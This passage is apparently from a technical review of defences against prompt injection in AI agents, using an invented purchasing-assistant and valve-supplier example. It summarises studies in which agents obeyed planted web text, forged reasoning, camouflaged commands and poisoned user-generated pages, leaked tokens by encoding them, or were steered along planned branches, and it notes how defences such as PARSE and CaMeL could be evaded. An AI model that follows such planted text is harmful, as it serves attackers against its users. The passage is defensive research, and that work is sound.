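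The same held for text written like a user's message, the usual form of an indirect injection. Across 200 conversations and four models, such text registered as user text with a probability of 76–88% even under the tool tag, and as tool text with a probability of at most 20%.

Ye and colleagues planted commands on web pages that an agent was summarising. A fake user command to upload a secret file succeeded in 0–2% of trials on most models. When the researchers added text in the style of the model's own reasoning, success rose to 56–70%. In a separate chat test, rewriting the forged reasoning in a neutral style without changing its argument cut success from 61% to 10%.

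The researchers also placed one fixed upload command in 212 framings and ran 1,000 attempts. The command succeeded in 2% of attempts in the group where it registered least as user text and 70% in the group where it registered most. Framings that declared the text to be from the user made up 24% of the set, but all of the 5% that registered most strongly as user text.

These results support the view that models give text authority partly based on how it sounds. The model may still represent the tag, because the probe measures one direction in the model's internal activity, and a different probe, trained on text whose style and tag disagree, might recover it. The probes cover only models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, so larger commercial models may differ.

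Labeling a passage doesn't guarantee that the model will act on the label. Role confusion also explains only part of the valve problem. The checklist version sounds like a buying guide, so a model that correctly treated it as retrieved text could still use its advice. Only marking the text as separate from the user's message wouldn't stop that. The model would also need to be told that a seller wrote the advice, and would have to give it less weight for that reason.

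### Marks and rewriting against camouflaged text

The early tests of spotlighting used undisguised commands. Pai (2026), in *Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks*, tested it and two other defences on the 45 synthetic tasks from the earlier detection study. Sandwiching repeats the user's task after the document, and paraphrasing has Claude Haiku 4.5 rewrite the document in neutral language before the agent reads it. The table gives the success rate of camouflaged attacks, with 90 trials per cell.

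| Agent's model | No defence | Spotlighting | Sandwiching | Paraphrasing | Paraphrasing and spotlighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.4% | 6.7% | 8.9% | 4.4% | 3.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.2% | 23.3% | 22.2% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 21.1% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 3.3% | 5.6% |

Spotlighting appears to halve the number of successful attacks on Claude Haiku, from 13 to 6, but the drop could be chance. It had no effect on the other two models. The difference between stock and camouflaged text was clearest on Gemini, where spotlighting cut the success rate of a stock override command from 38.9% to 11.1% but barely changed the rate for camouflaged attacks. That fits Google's finding about trigger words, although the two systems marked their text differently.

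Pai used only delimiters, the form that Hines and colleagues advise against, so the test leaves open whether datamarking would do better.

Paraphrasing was the only single defence that clearly helped on all three models. It treats every document alike, whoever wrote it, so it isn't a provenance check. Pai argues that camouflaged text relies on an authoritative tone, which neutral rewriting removes while keeping the facts. Without a defence, financial documents were the most vulnerable, with attack success of 26.7–33.3% across the three models. Paraphrasing lowered that to 3.3–13.3%, and Pai suggests that some of their authoritative phrasing survives the rewrite.

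### PARSE

Paraphrasing then failed on real documents. *PARSE*, by the same author, tested paraphrasing on 122 company filings, regulations, research abstracts and incident reports in which a language model had inserted camouflaged attacks. Attacks succeeded 24.6% of the time with paraphrasing and 25.4% without it. Paraphrasing also removed information. In one filing, it replaced exact sales figures with a remark about substantial growth. A purchasing assistant would similarly lose a figure it needs if a rewrite changed a delivery time of 18 days to "fast delivery".

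PARSE is an attempt to rewrite only the suspicious sentences and keep the facts. It works in six steps:

1. A language model identifies the document's field, such as finance or law.
2. It scores from 0 to 1 how strongly the document directs its reader. Documents below 0.5 get an ordinary paraphrase and skip the remaining analysis.
3. For the others, the model labels each sentence as factual, directive or mixed, scores how likely it is to be planted, and lists the facts.
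4. A stronger model rewrites sentences that score 0.6 or more, lightly edits those from 0.3 to 0.6, and leaves the rest alone. Every listed fact must remain.
5. Another check looks for missing facts and can send the document back once.
6. The system outputs the new text with the scores and facts behind it.

The agent in the test ran on Claude Haiku 4.5.

| Defence | Attack success | Tasks completed |
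|---|---|---|
| None | 25.4% | 91.8% |
| Spotlighting | 18.9% | 92.6% |
| Sandwiching | 18.9% | 91.0% |
| Paraphrasing | 24.6% | 82.8% |
| PARSE | 15.6% | 86.9% |

PARSE had the lowest attack success, but its improvement over no defence isn't statistically significant after correcting for the study's seven comparisons (p = 0.014, against a threshold of 0.0071). With PARSE, 4 fewer attacks in 122 succeeded than with spotlighting, but 7 fewer tasks were completed. Spotlighting costs almost nothing, while PARSE needs three to five model calls and about $0.01 per document. PARSE can run just once per document, when the system adds it to the index, so 10,000 documents would cost about $100.

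The scores separated planted sentences from genuine ones fairly well, averaging 0.406 for planted sentences and 0.019 for genuine ones. Formal words such as "shall" hardly raised the scores of genuine sentences, whereas wording rules applied to professional text most often fail by mistaking such words for signs of an injection. But only 42.2% of planted sentences reached 0.6, the score that triggers a full rewrite.

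Pai did not test PARSE against an attacker who knows how it works, but points out two weaknesses that such an attacker could use. A planted text with a mild tone could stay below 0.5 and receive only the paraphrase, which had shown no benefit on these documents. In the test, 59% of documents received only the paraphrase. An attacker could also word the planted content as a fact, which the system must preserve. The false claim about Tarrow's certificate would pass through this way.

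PARSE records what it did to each sentence. Although its full name calls it provenance-aware, it doesn't check where a document came from or who could have changed it, so a developer who uses it should still attach the source record to the rewritten text.

### Requiring independent support

A label alone isn't enough to judge a claim that would change the comparison. Zendel and colleagues tested a rule for such claims against their fake safety complaints. The rule, an instruction in the system prompt, covers accidents, injuries, illness, negligence, and missing licences or insurance.

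Under the rule, a model must treat a safety claim as unverified if only a small minority of sources make it, or if the accounts closely resemble each other in wording, timing or story. The model may mention an unverified claim, but it can't use it to rule out a provider until sources outside that group support the claim.

Across 450 answers from three models, the rule cut the share that recommended the attacker's invented company from 68.4% to 3.6%. The share fell from 88.0% to 8.7% on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and to about 1% on Grok 4.3 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The models still mentioned the planted hazard in 98.4% of answers, so the claim remained visible to users, but the share of answers that ruled out a real provider because of it fell from 90.9% to 4.0%.

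The attackers in this test did not know about the rule. An attacker who did could post the complaint from more accounts, on more sites and in more varied words, but Zendel and colleagues did not test that case. They tested only false hazards, so a model that disregarded every safety claim would have scored just as well. The rule also delays a true warning from a single source until other sources support it.

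That delay could be dangerous for pressure valves. The first notice of a defect often comes from the manufacturer alone. The developer could add an exception for warnings on the manufacturer's or a regulator's domain, since both have the authority to issue a recall. The exception must depend on the recorded domain because a seller can easily imitate the format of a notice, as the valve page shows.

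The rule doesn't cover endorsements. The claim that only Tarrow holds a required certificate implies that its rivals lack one, so a model might apply the rule or treat the claim as praise. A developer would need to rewrite the rule to cover any claim that could decide the comparison, then test it again.

### Where source checks fail

A trusted domain can host text written by strangers. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) studied agents that run many searches and write a report with citations. Across 176 questions, 17–23% of the pages that three open systems retrieved came from sites such as Reddit and Wikipedia, and the same few pages kept coming up for different questions on a topic.

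The researchers simulated an attacker who adds as few as 13 words to one of these pages. The search returned the changed page in 57–76% of runs, and when it did, the planted name appeared in 38–51% of reports. Multiplying the two ranges gives roughly 22–39% of all runs. This is lower than the paper's abstract suggests, because the abstract doesn't mention that the reports were counted only when the search returned the page. The planted words were about as effective in full Reddit threads, where they made up at most 4% of the text and the name appeared in 30–53% of reports.

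Blocking all user-generated content stopped the attack but made the reports worse. For a purchasing assistant, the same policy would remove the trade directory, along with any small supplier that has no other page. Recording who can edit each part of a page is less drastic, because the system can keep a comment without treating it as the site's own statement.

If an attacker logs in as one of Norvane's staff, a planted passage will look legitimate in that record. The domain and write access will both be correct, and the signature may also be valid if the attacker has stolen the key. The date of the last change is then the most useful remaining evidence. A certificate claim that has been on a page for a year deserves more confidence than one that appeared overnight, so the system could hold back recent changes to decisive claims until someone confirms them. This rule would also delay some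 genuine updates from honest suppliers.

Look-alike domains are easier to handle because a program can compare addresses character by character, while a reader sees only a familiar name. The DeBank copy would have failed an exact match against a list of official domains. Suppliers that aren't on the list would fail too, so for them the developer can instead flag names that differ from a listed one by a character or an ending, though this may also flag an unrelated firm with a similar name.

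Copied claims undermine the corroboration rule. Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, describe a televised investigation from March 2026 that invented a fitness tracker called Apollo-9 and posted many fake reviews, rankings and testimonials for it online. Several chatbots then recommended the product. A system that counted pages would have found broad agreement, even though every page had the same author.

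Bi and colleagues built a controlled version of this problem, with about 72,000 real web pages and 770 planted ones. They presented each false claim in three ways: as a bare assertion, as part of a natural-looking guide, and with apparent support from ratings, certificates and user reports. They gave ten agents up to ten rounds of searching and reading. The agents became worse at recognising the false evidence as its apparent support grew. A prompt urging caution made them check more often, but agents that had already accepted a claim rarely dropped it after checking.

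Copies make a claim look better supported than it is. Suppose a source is four times as likely to state a claim when the claim is true as when it is false. Three independent sources multiply the odds that the claim is true by 4 × 4 × 4, or 64. If two of them only copied the third, the three multiply the odds by only 4. A system should therefore count origins instead of pages. It can group pages that share an owner, repeat the same unusual phrases or link to the same original. An attacker who writes each page afresh under a different name would still get past this grouping, so for the most important claims the system needs a source that has its own information, such as the body that issues the certificate.

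Summaries can erase the record of where a claim came from. If the assistant condenses the ten valve pages into notes and stores them for the next buyer, the assistant becomes the author of the text, and a system that trusts its own notes would trust the seller's claim more than it did when the claim was on the directory. The safe rule is that any summary, translation or rewrite keeps a record of all its sources and is trusted only as much as the least trusted one. Under this rule, a single summary of ten pages with different levels of trust would be marked entirely as untrusted if any page was untrusted. Summarising each source separately avoids that and keeps every claim next to its origin.

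### The record for the valve page

The purchasing assistant now has more to go on than the wording of its ten pages. In the invented example, the records for four of its passages might look like this:

| Passage | What the system established | What the assistant may take from it |
|---|---|---|
| Directory page promoting Tarrow | any registered seller can post; text changed two days ago | Tarrow's price and delivery time, as the seller's own statements |
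| Description on Norvane's product page | Norvane's listed domain; only staff can edit | Norvane's price and delivery time, as its own statements |
| Comment on Norvane's product page | any visitor can post | nothing that decides the comparison without independent support |
| Certificate register | the standards body's listed domain | which suppliers hold the certificate |

The record for the directory page is the same whether the seller uses the original order, the descriptive remark, the checklist or the false certificate claim, although the developer's wording rules gave those versions scores from 6 down to 1. In the split version, both passages have this record because the system copied it to each part of the page.

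The assistant can now test the certificate claim by looking up Norvane and Pellick in the register. If either is listed, the claim is false. If the register is unavailable, the assistant can attribute the claim to the seller and leave the ranking unchanged. The assistant can't tell from the record whether Tarrow will deliver on time, since that information comes from Tarrow in any case.

The developer still has to test whether the model uses the labels, and a matched pair can do this, as it did for wording. The developer gives the assistant the same passage twice, labelled once as coming from an open directory and once as coming from the standards body's own site, and compares the tables over many runs. If Tarrow's position is the same with both, the labels are not affecting its placement. In that case, a program should apply the record before the model writes, for instance by filling in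 the certificate column directly from the register.

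## Limiting what retrieved text can cause

If a program fills in the certificate column from the register, the seller's text can't get into that column, however the seller words it. A developer can limit the assistant's actions in the same way, by assuming that some planted text will get past every filter and that the model will follow it, and then restricting what the model can do in that case.

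### Lists of permitted destinations

The simplest restriction is a list of addresses to which the assistant may send data. A program checks each request before it goes out and blocks any whose address isn't on the list. The program checks only the address, so if a planted sentence causes the model to try to send the buyer's contracts to an unlisted address, the request is blocked whether the sentence was an open command or a remark about a checksum, and whether the contracts are in plain text or encoded.

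Rahman and Kim compared this list with other defences, using their reworded pages that try to make an agent leak a secret token. The agent in this comparison ran on Llama 3.1 8B.

| Defence | Reworded attacks that leaked the token |
|---|---|
| None | 21.2% |
| Channel separation (the page goes in its own input field) | 38.8% |
| SecAlign | 32.5% |
| Destination list | 0% |
| Split between a planner and a reader | 0% |

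SecAlign was working as designed. It stopped a stock override command in all 20 trials, while the model without SecAlign training obeyed it every time. But SecAlign's training covers text tasks, and this agent used tools.

Rahman and Kim decline to rank the three defences that leaked because they attribute the differences to variation between runs. But the gap between 21.2% and 38.8% is larger than any they measured between two runs of the same test, so channel separation may have made this agent worse.

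The test recorded no leaks with the destination list because the list blocks every request to a server other than the trusted one, and a leak meant that the token reached such a server. Only a bug in the program could have produced a different result. The protection also extends to wordings that nobody has tried, provided that every outgoing request passes through the check.

A leak rate of zero is less secure when it depends on the model's judgement. On GPT-4o, Rahman and Kim added a confidentiality clause to the prompt that named several forbidden acts, such as signing or encoding the token, and prohibited sending it "in any form". The leak rate fell from 31.9% to zero in 120 trials. When they kept the list of acts but removed the catch-all phrase, the token leaked in 48.8% of 80 trials.

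Checking the outgoing text instead of its address makes the defense depend on wording again. When the planted text asked for the token in encoded form, a program that searched for the token lowered leaks only from 56.7% to 50.0%. Decoding the expected encodings didn't solve this, because a token in a new encoding still got through.

Destination lists suit an assistant whose contacts the developer can name in advance. A purchasing assistant that looks for new suppliers has to open unfamiliar pages. Even a request to read a page can leak data, because the model can write a contract price into the address. The developer could let the assistant browse freely while it holds nothing confidential and apply the list once it has the contracts.

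An attacker can also misuse a permitted site. If the assistant sends enquiries through the trade directory, the directory has to be on the list. But it forwards enquiries to any registered seller, so an attacker who registers as one could receive them. Tallam and Miller (2025) raise the same problem with email in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, since an injected instruction can get the assistant to hide sensitive data in a plausible message. For such sites, the rule has to cover the recipient as well as the domain.

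### Separating the reader from the planner

In the split design that Rahman and Kim tested, a planner chooses the tool call without seeing the page, and a reader summarises the page without access to the token. Planted text can distort the summary, but the reader has no token to leak, so the result of zero leaks follows mostly from the design. Rahman and Kim mention one leak by the planner in 100 trials with openly worded attacks, but elsewhere they report none in the same 100 trials.

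Rahman and Kim had to measure the split's effect on utility, but not its security. They report 90% utility because nine of ten summaries of clean pages named the page's main entities. With only ten pages, the true rate could be anywhere from about 60% to 98%. The task was also easy for a split design, because the agent's next step never depended on the page's content.

The idea comes from *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023). A privileged model has access to tools and interacts with the user, while a quarantined model processes untrusted text without access to tools. The privileged model refers to the quarantined model's output by a label and never receives its contents.

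This keeps planted text from adding steps, but the text can still change the data those steps use. Suppose the buyer asks the assistant to send a drawing to the sales address on Norvane's product page. A visitor's comment on that page could make the quarantined model return a different address. The assistant would follow the planned steps and send the drawing to the attacker.

### CaMeL step by step

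Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind designed CaMeL, published in 2025, to close that gap. It tracks where each piece of data came from. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, and Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe its workings, which would apply to the drawing like this:

1. The privileged model sees only the buyer's request and the descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that fetches the page, extracts the sales address and sends the drawing there.
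2. An interpreter runs the program. It stores the page in a variable, so the privileged model never reads it.
3. The quarantined model reads the page and returns the one item requested, in the form of an email address.
4. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and with the people allowed to read it. A value computed from other values inherits their tags, so the address counts as coming from the web page.
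5. Before each tool call, a policy checks the tool, its arguments and their tags. Because the recipient came from an untrusted source, the policy blocks the email or asks the buyer to approve it.

The attacker can reword the comment without limit, but every address extracted from the page will have the same tag.

### What CaMeL costs

Most measurements of CaMeL use AgentDojo, the set of simulated workplaces. Tallam and Miller cite the original paper's completion rate of 67%. Two later tests found much lower rates.

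| Test | Successful attacks | Harmless tasks completed with CaMeL | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SecureClaw* | 0 of 629 | 29.9% | 60.8% with the paper's own defence |
| Xu and colleagues | 20 of 13,935 | 24.9% | 59.4% with no defence |

Both *SecureClaw* (2026) and *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) promote systems that compete with CaMeL, and *SecureClaw* used an adapted version of CaMeL. Xu and colleagues tested mostly small models, with 13 of the 15 having 12 billion parameters or fewer. These models often failed to write a program that would run, and one failed in up to 68% of trials. Models that are better at programming should fail fewer tasks.

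CaMeL also takes more computation. In tests by Xu and colleagues, it used about 94,000 tokens per task, compared with 28,000 for an undefended agent. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found a similar ratio on GPT-4o, with 2.82 times the input tokens and 2.73 times the output tokens on the median task.

The design itself causes some of the lost tasks, because the privileged model must write its program before the page is read. It can't plan for a request to follow whatever instructions are in a supplier's email. Willison's *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) quotes a paper by 11 researchers that openly accepts this trade-off and proposes designs that prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks.

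In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tried to prepare for unexpected screens by writing many alternative branches into each plan in advance. Their agents operate a computer through its screen, where a cookie banner or login page may appear at any point. The average plan had about 40 branches, compared with about 4 for AgentDojo tasks. This design kept up to 57% of the performance that leading models achieve without the restriction.

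### FIDES step by step

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that also tracks data but lets the model plan one step at a time. Each piece of data has an integrity label, which marks it as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which lists who may read it. When the system combines data, the result is untrusted if any part is untrusted, and only people allowed to read every part may read the result.

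1. A tool returns data with its labels, such as a web page marked untrusted.
2. If that data would make the conversation less trusted, the system stores it in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name.
3. The planning model can pass the variable to another tool, or have an isolated model extract something from it into a new variable.
4. The planning model can also open a variable, but the whole conversation then takes on that variable's labels.
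5. Before each tool call, a program applies the policies. One policy allows a consequential act only if the conversation that led to it is trusted. Another allows data to leave only if every recipient may read it.

FIDES can also limit an extracted answer to a fixed form, such as yes or no. A yes or no cannot contain an instruction, so a policy may still let the planning model act after reading it. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their AgentDojo test because few of the tasks needed it.

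The table gives the share of tasks that GPT-4o completed with no attack present. The basic agent reads everything directly.

| AgentDojo setting | Basic agent, no policies | Basic agent, with policies | FIDES, with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The researchers counted 152 successful attacks against the basic agent with no policies and none against either agent with policies. FIDES without its policies let through 21 attacks, so the security comes from the policies. Hiding text in variables mainly recovers some of the tasks the policies would otherwise block. Travel is the exception because its policies block little and GPT-4o often handled the variables badly. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

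The zero depends on correct labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so their labels fitted the test exactly. A developer, who doesn't know the attacks in advance, has to decide which fields a stranger could have written. If the system wrongly labels a visitor's comment as Norvane's own text, the policy will treat it as trusted.

### Gaps at the edges

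A guarantee covers only the part of the system where the tracking works. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found a leak in how CaMeL handles conditions. CaMeL marks a variable as secret when a step that depends on a secret condition changes it. If the condition fails and the step doesn't run, the variable stays marked public, even though its unchanged value reveals that the condition failed. CaMeL also retries failed programs outside the tracked area, so an attacker could repeat the leak and recover a whole secret one bit at a time.

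Garby and colleagues built an agent with tracking that covers these cases and has machine-checked proofs. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs. Without its policy checks, CaMeL completed about as many tasks as this agent, and turning the checks on halved CaMeL's completion rate.

Text can also lose its tag when one agent passes it to another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) protected three cooperating agents with CaMeL and planted an instruction in a database of job applicants. One agent read the database, and a second put a summary of it into a request to the third. The third treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it emailed the applicants' data to an outside address.

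On the wider benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no protection, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with a protocol that sends instructions and untrusted data separately. These agents ran without data policies, and such policies might have blocked the email. Still, a buyer's firm that has one agent research suppliers and another place orders needs to keep instructions and untrusted data separate when one agent passes information to the other.

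Xu and colleagues found that the agent's own model is a poor choice for writing the policies. When models wrote their own permissions under Progent, 676 of 13,935 attacks succeeded. CapLite, their alternative, derives its rules from the tool descriptions and fixes the list of actions before the agent reads anything. It then allows an action only if every recipient, amount and object involved is given in the user's request. None of the 13,935 attacks succeeded against CapLite, which again follows from the design. The agents completed 28.1% of harmless tasks.

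Nikolaou and colleagues add that a CaMeL policy checks one tool call at a time. A firm might require that every order end with either a delivery or a cancellation, which can't be verified from a single call. *CaMeLoT* checks the whole plan against such rules before the first step runs.

### Asking a person

When a rule can't determine whether an action is safe, these systems can ask the user. CaMeL can ask about an unfamiliar recipient, and CapLite asks when a needed value appears only in retrieved data. Xu and colleagues counted every such question as a failed task, so CapLite would complete somewhat more tasks if a person were available to answer.

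People who receive many such questions may start saying yes by habit. Willison, Costa and colleagues, and Tallam and Miller all warn of this, but none of them measured how often users of an AI assistant approve a harmful action.

Tallam and Miller suggest requiring approval only for consequential actions. Reading public data would need none. A change within the user's own files would need a quick confirmation if untrusted data affected it, and an email or payment would need a stronger check.

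A program should write the question from the actual tool call, giving the supplier, the amount and the account to be paid. If the model wrote the question, planted text could influence the description of the action. The question should also show the source of each value, because an account number from a firm's records is more trustworthy than one from a web page.

Even a careful buyer can approve the wrong order. If the false certificate claim has already put Tarrow first in the table, the buyer will expect a question about ordering from Tarrow. The buyer would need to see that the only source for the certificate is a seller's post on an open directory.

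### When the assistant only recommends

An assistant that can only search and write a table can't place an order or send a contract. If it also holds no confidential data, planted text can at worst distort the table.

The defences above offer little protection against an attack that aims only to put Tarrow first. Costa and colleagues treat replies to the user as inconsequential, and they discounted some attacks that only altered text. Xu and colleagues excluded 20 attack cases from their success rate because the attacker wanted only a sentence in the final answer, which CapLite doesn't protect. The reports of zero successful attacks on AgentDojo therefore don't cover this kind of attack.

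The developer can still use the split design for the table. A quarantined reader would receive one supplier's page at a time and fill in the price, delivery time and certificate number. An ordinary program would then sort the suppliers by the buyer's criteria. The table would have no field for the sentence about ranking Tarrow first, and Tarrow's page could affect only Tarrow's row. None of the studies tests this arrangement, and it works only for criteria that the buyer can express as numbers or fixed categories.

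False values would still get through. A seller who claims 5-day delivery when it really takes 18 days moves up the table without giving any instruction. Limiting the reader to short answers doesn't help, because choosing one of three suppliers takes less than two bits of information. A single false "yes" to "Is Tarrow the only certified supplier?" could decide the comparison.

### When the assistant can order

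An assistant with access to the ordering system can make a bad purchase, not just a bad recommendation. The purchase is also a specific action that the developer can control.

| Aim of the planted text | Assistant that only recommends | Assistant that can order |
|---|---|---|
| Send the buyer's contracts to a stranger | impossible if it holds no contracts | a destination list or a policy on readers can block it |
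| Place an order nobody requested | impossible | a plan fixed before reading blocks it |
| Switch a requested order to Tarrow | impossible | a rule blocks it if the buyer named the supplier |
| Put Tarrow first by an instruction | possible, unless a program sorts the table | the same, and an order may follow |
| Put Tarrow first by a false claim | possible | the same, and an order may follow |

The buyer's protection depends on the request. If the buyer asks for 40 valves from Norvane at no more than a stated price, a rule like CapLite's prevents retrieved text from changing the supplier or the quantity. If the buyer instead asks for 40 from the best supplier, the assistant has to get the name from the comparison, so it must ask for approval or rely on what it read.

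A fixed plan can still lead an assistant to order from the wrong supplier. If the plan is to order from the only supplier with the required certificate, the false claim sends the order to Tarrow, even though every step was in the plan before the assistant opened a page. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. They demonstrated it with fake cookie banners that led agents to an attacker's site through steps their plans allowed. One of their countermeasures was to compare the answers of two independent models, but they also built altered images to defeat it.

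For the valves, the developer can have the plan fetch the certificate from the standards body's register and stop if the register doesn't respond. Prices and delivery times have no such register, so any order that depends on them should require the buyer's approval, and the approval request should name the seller as the source.
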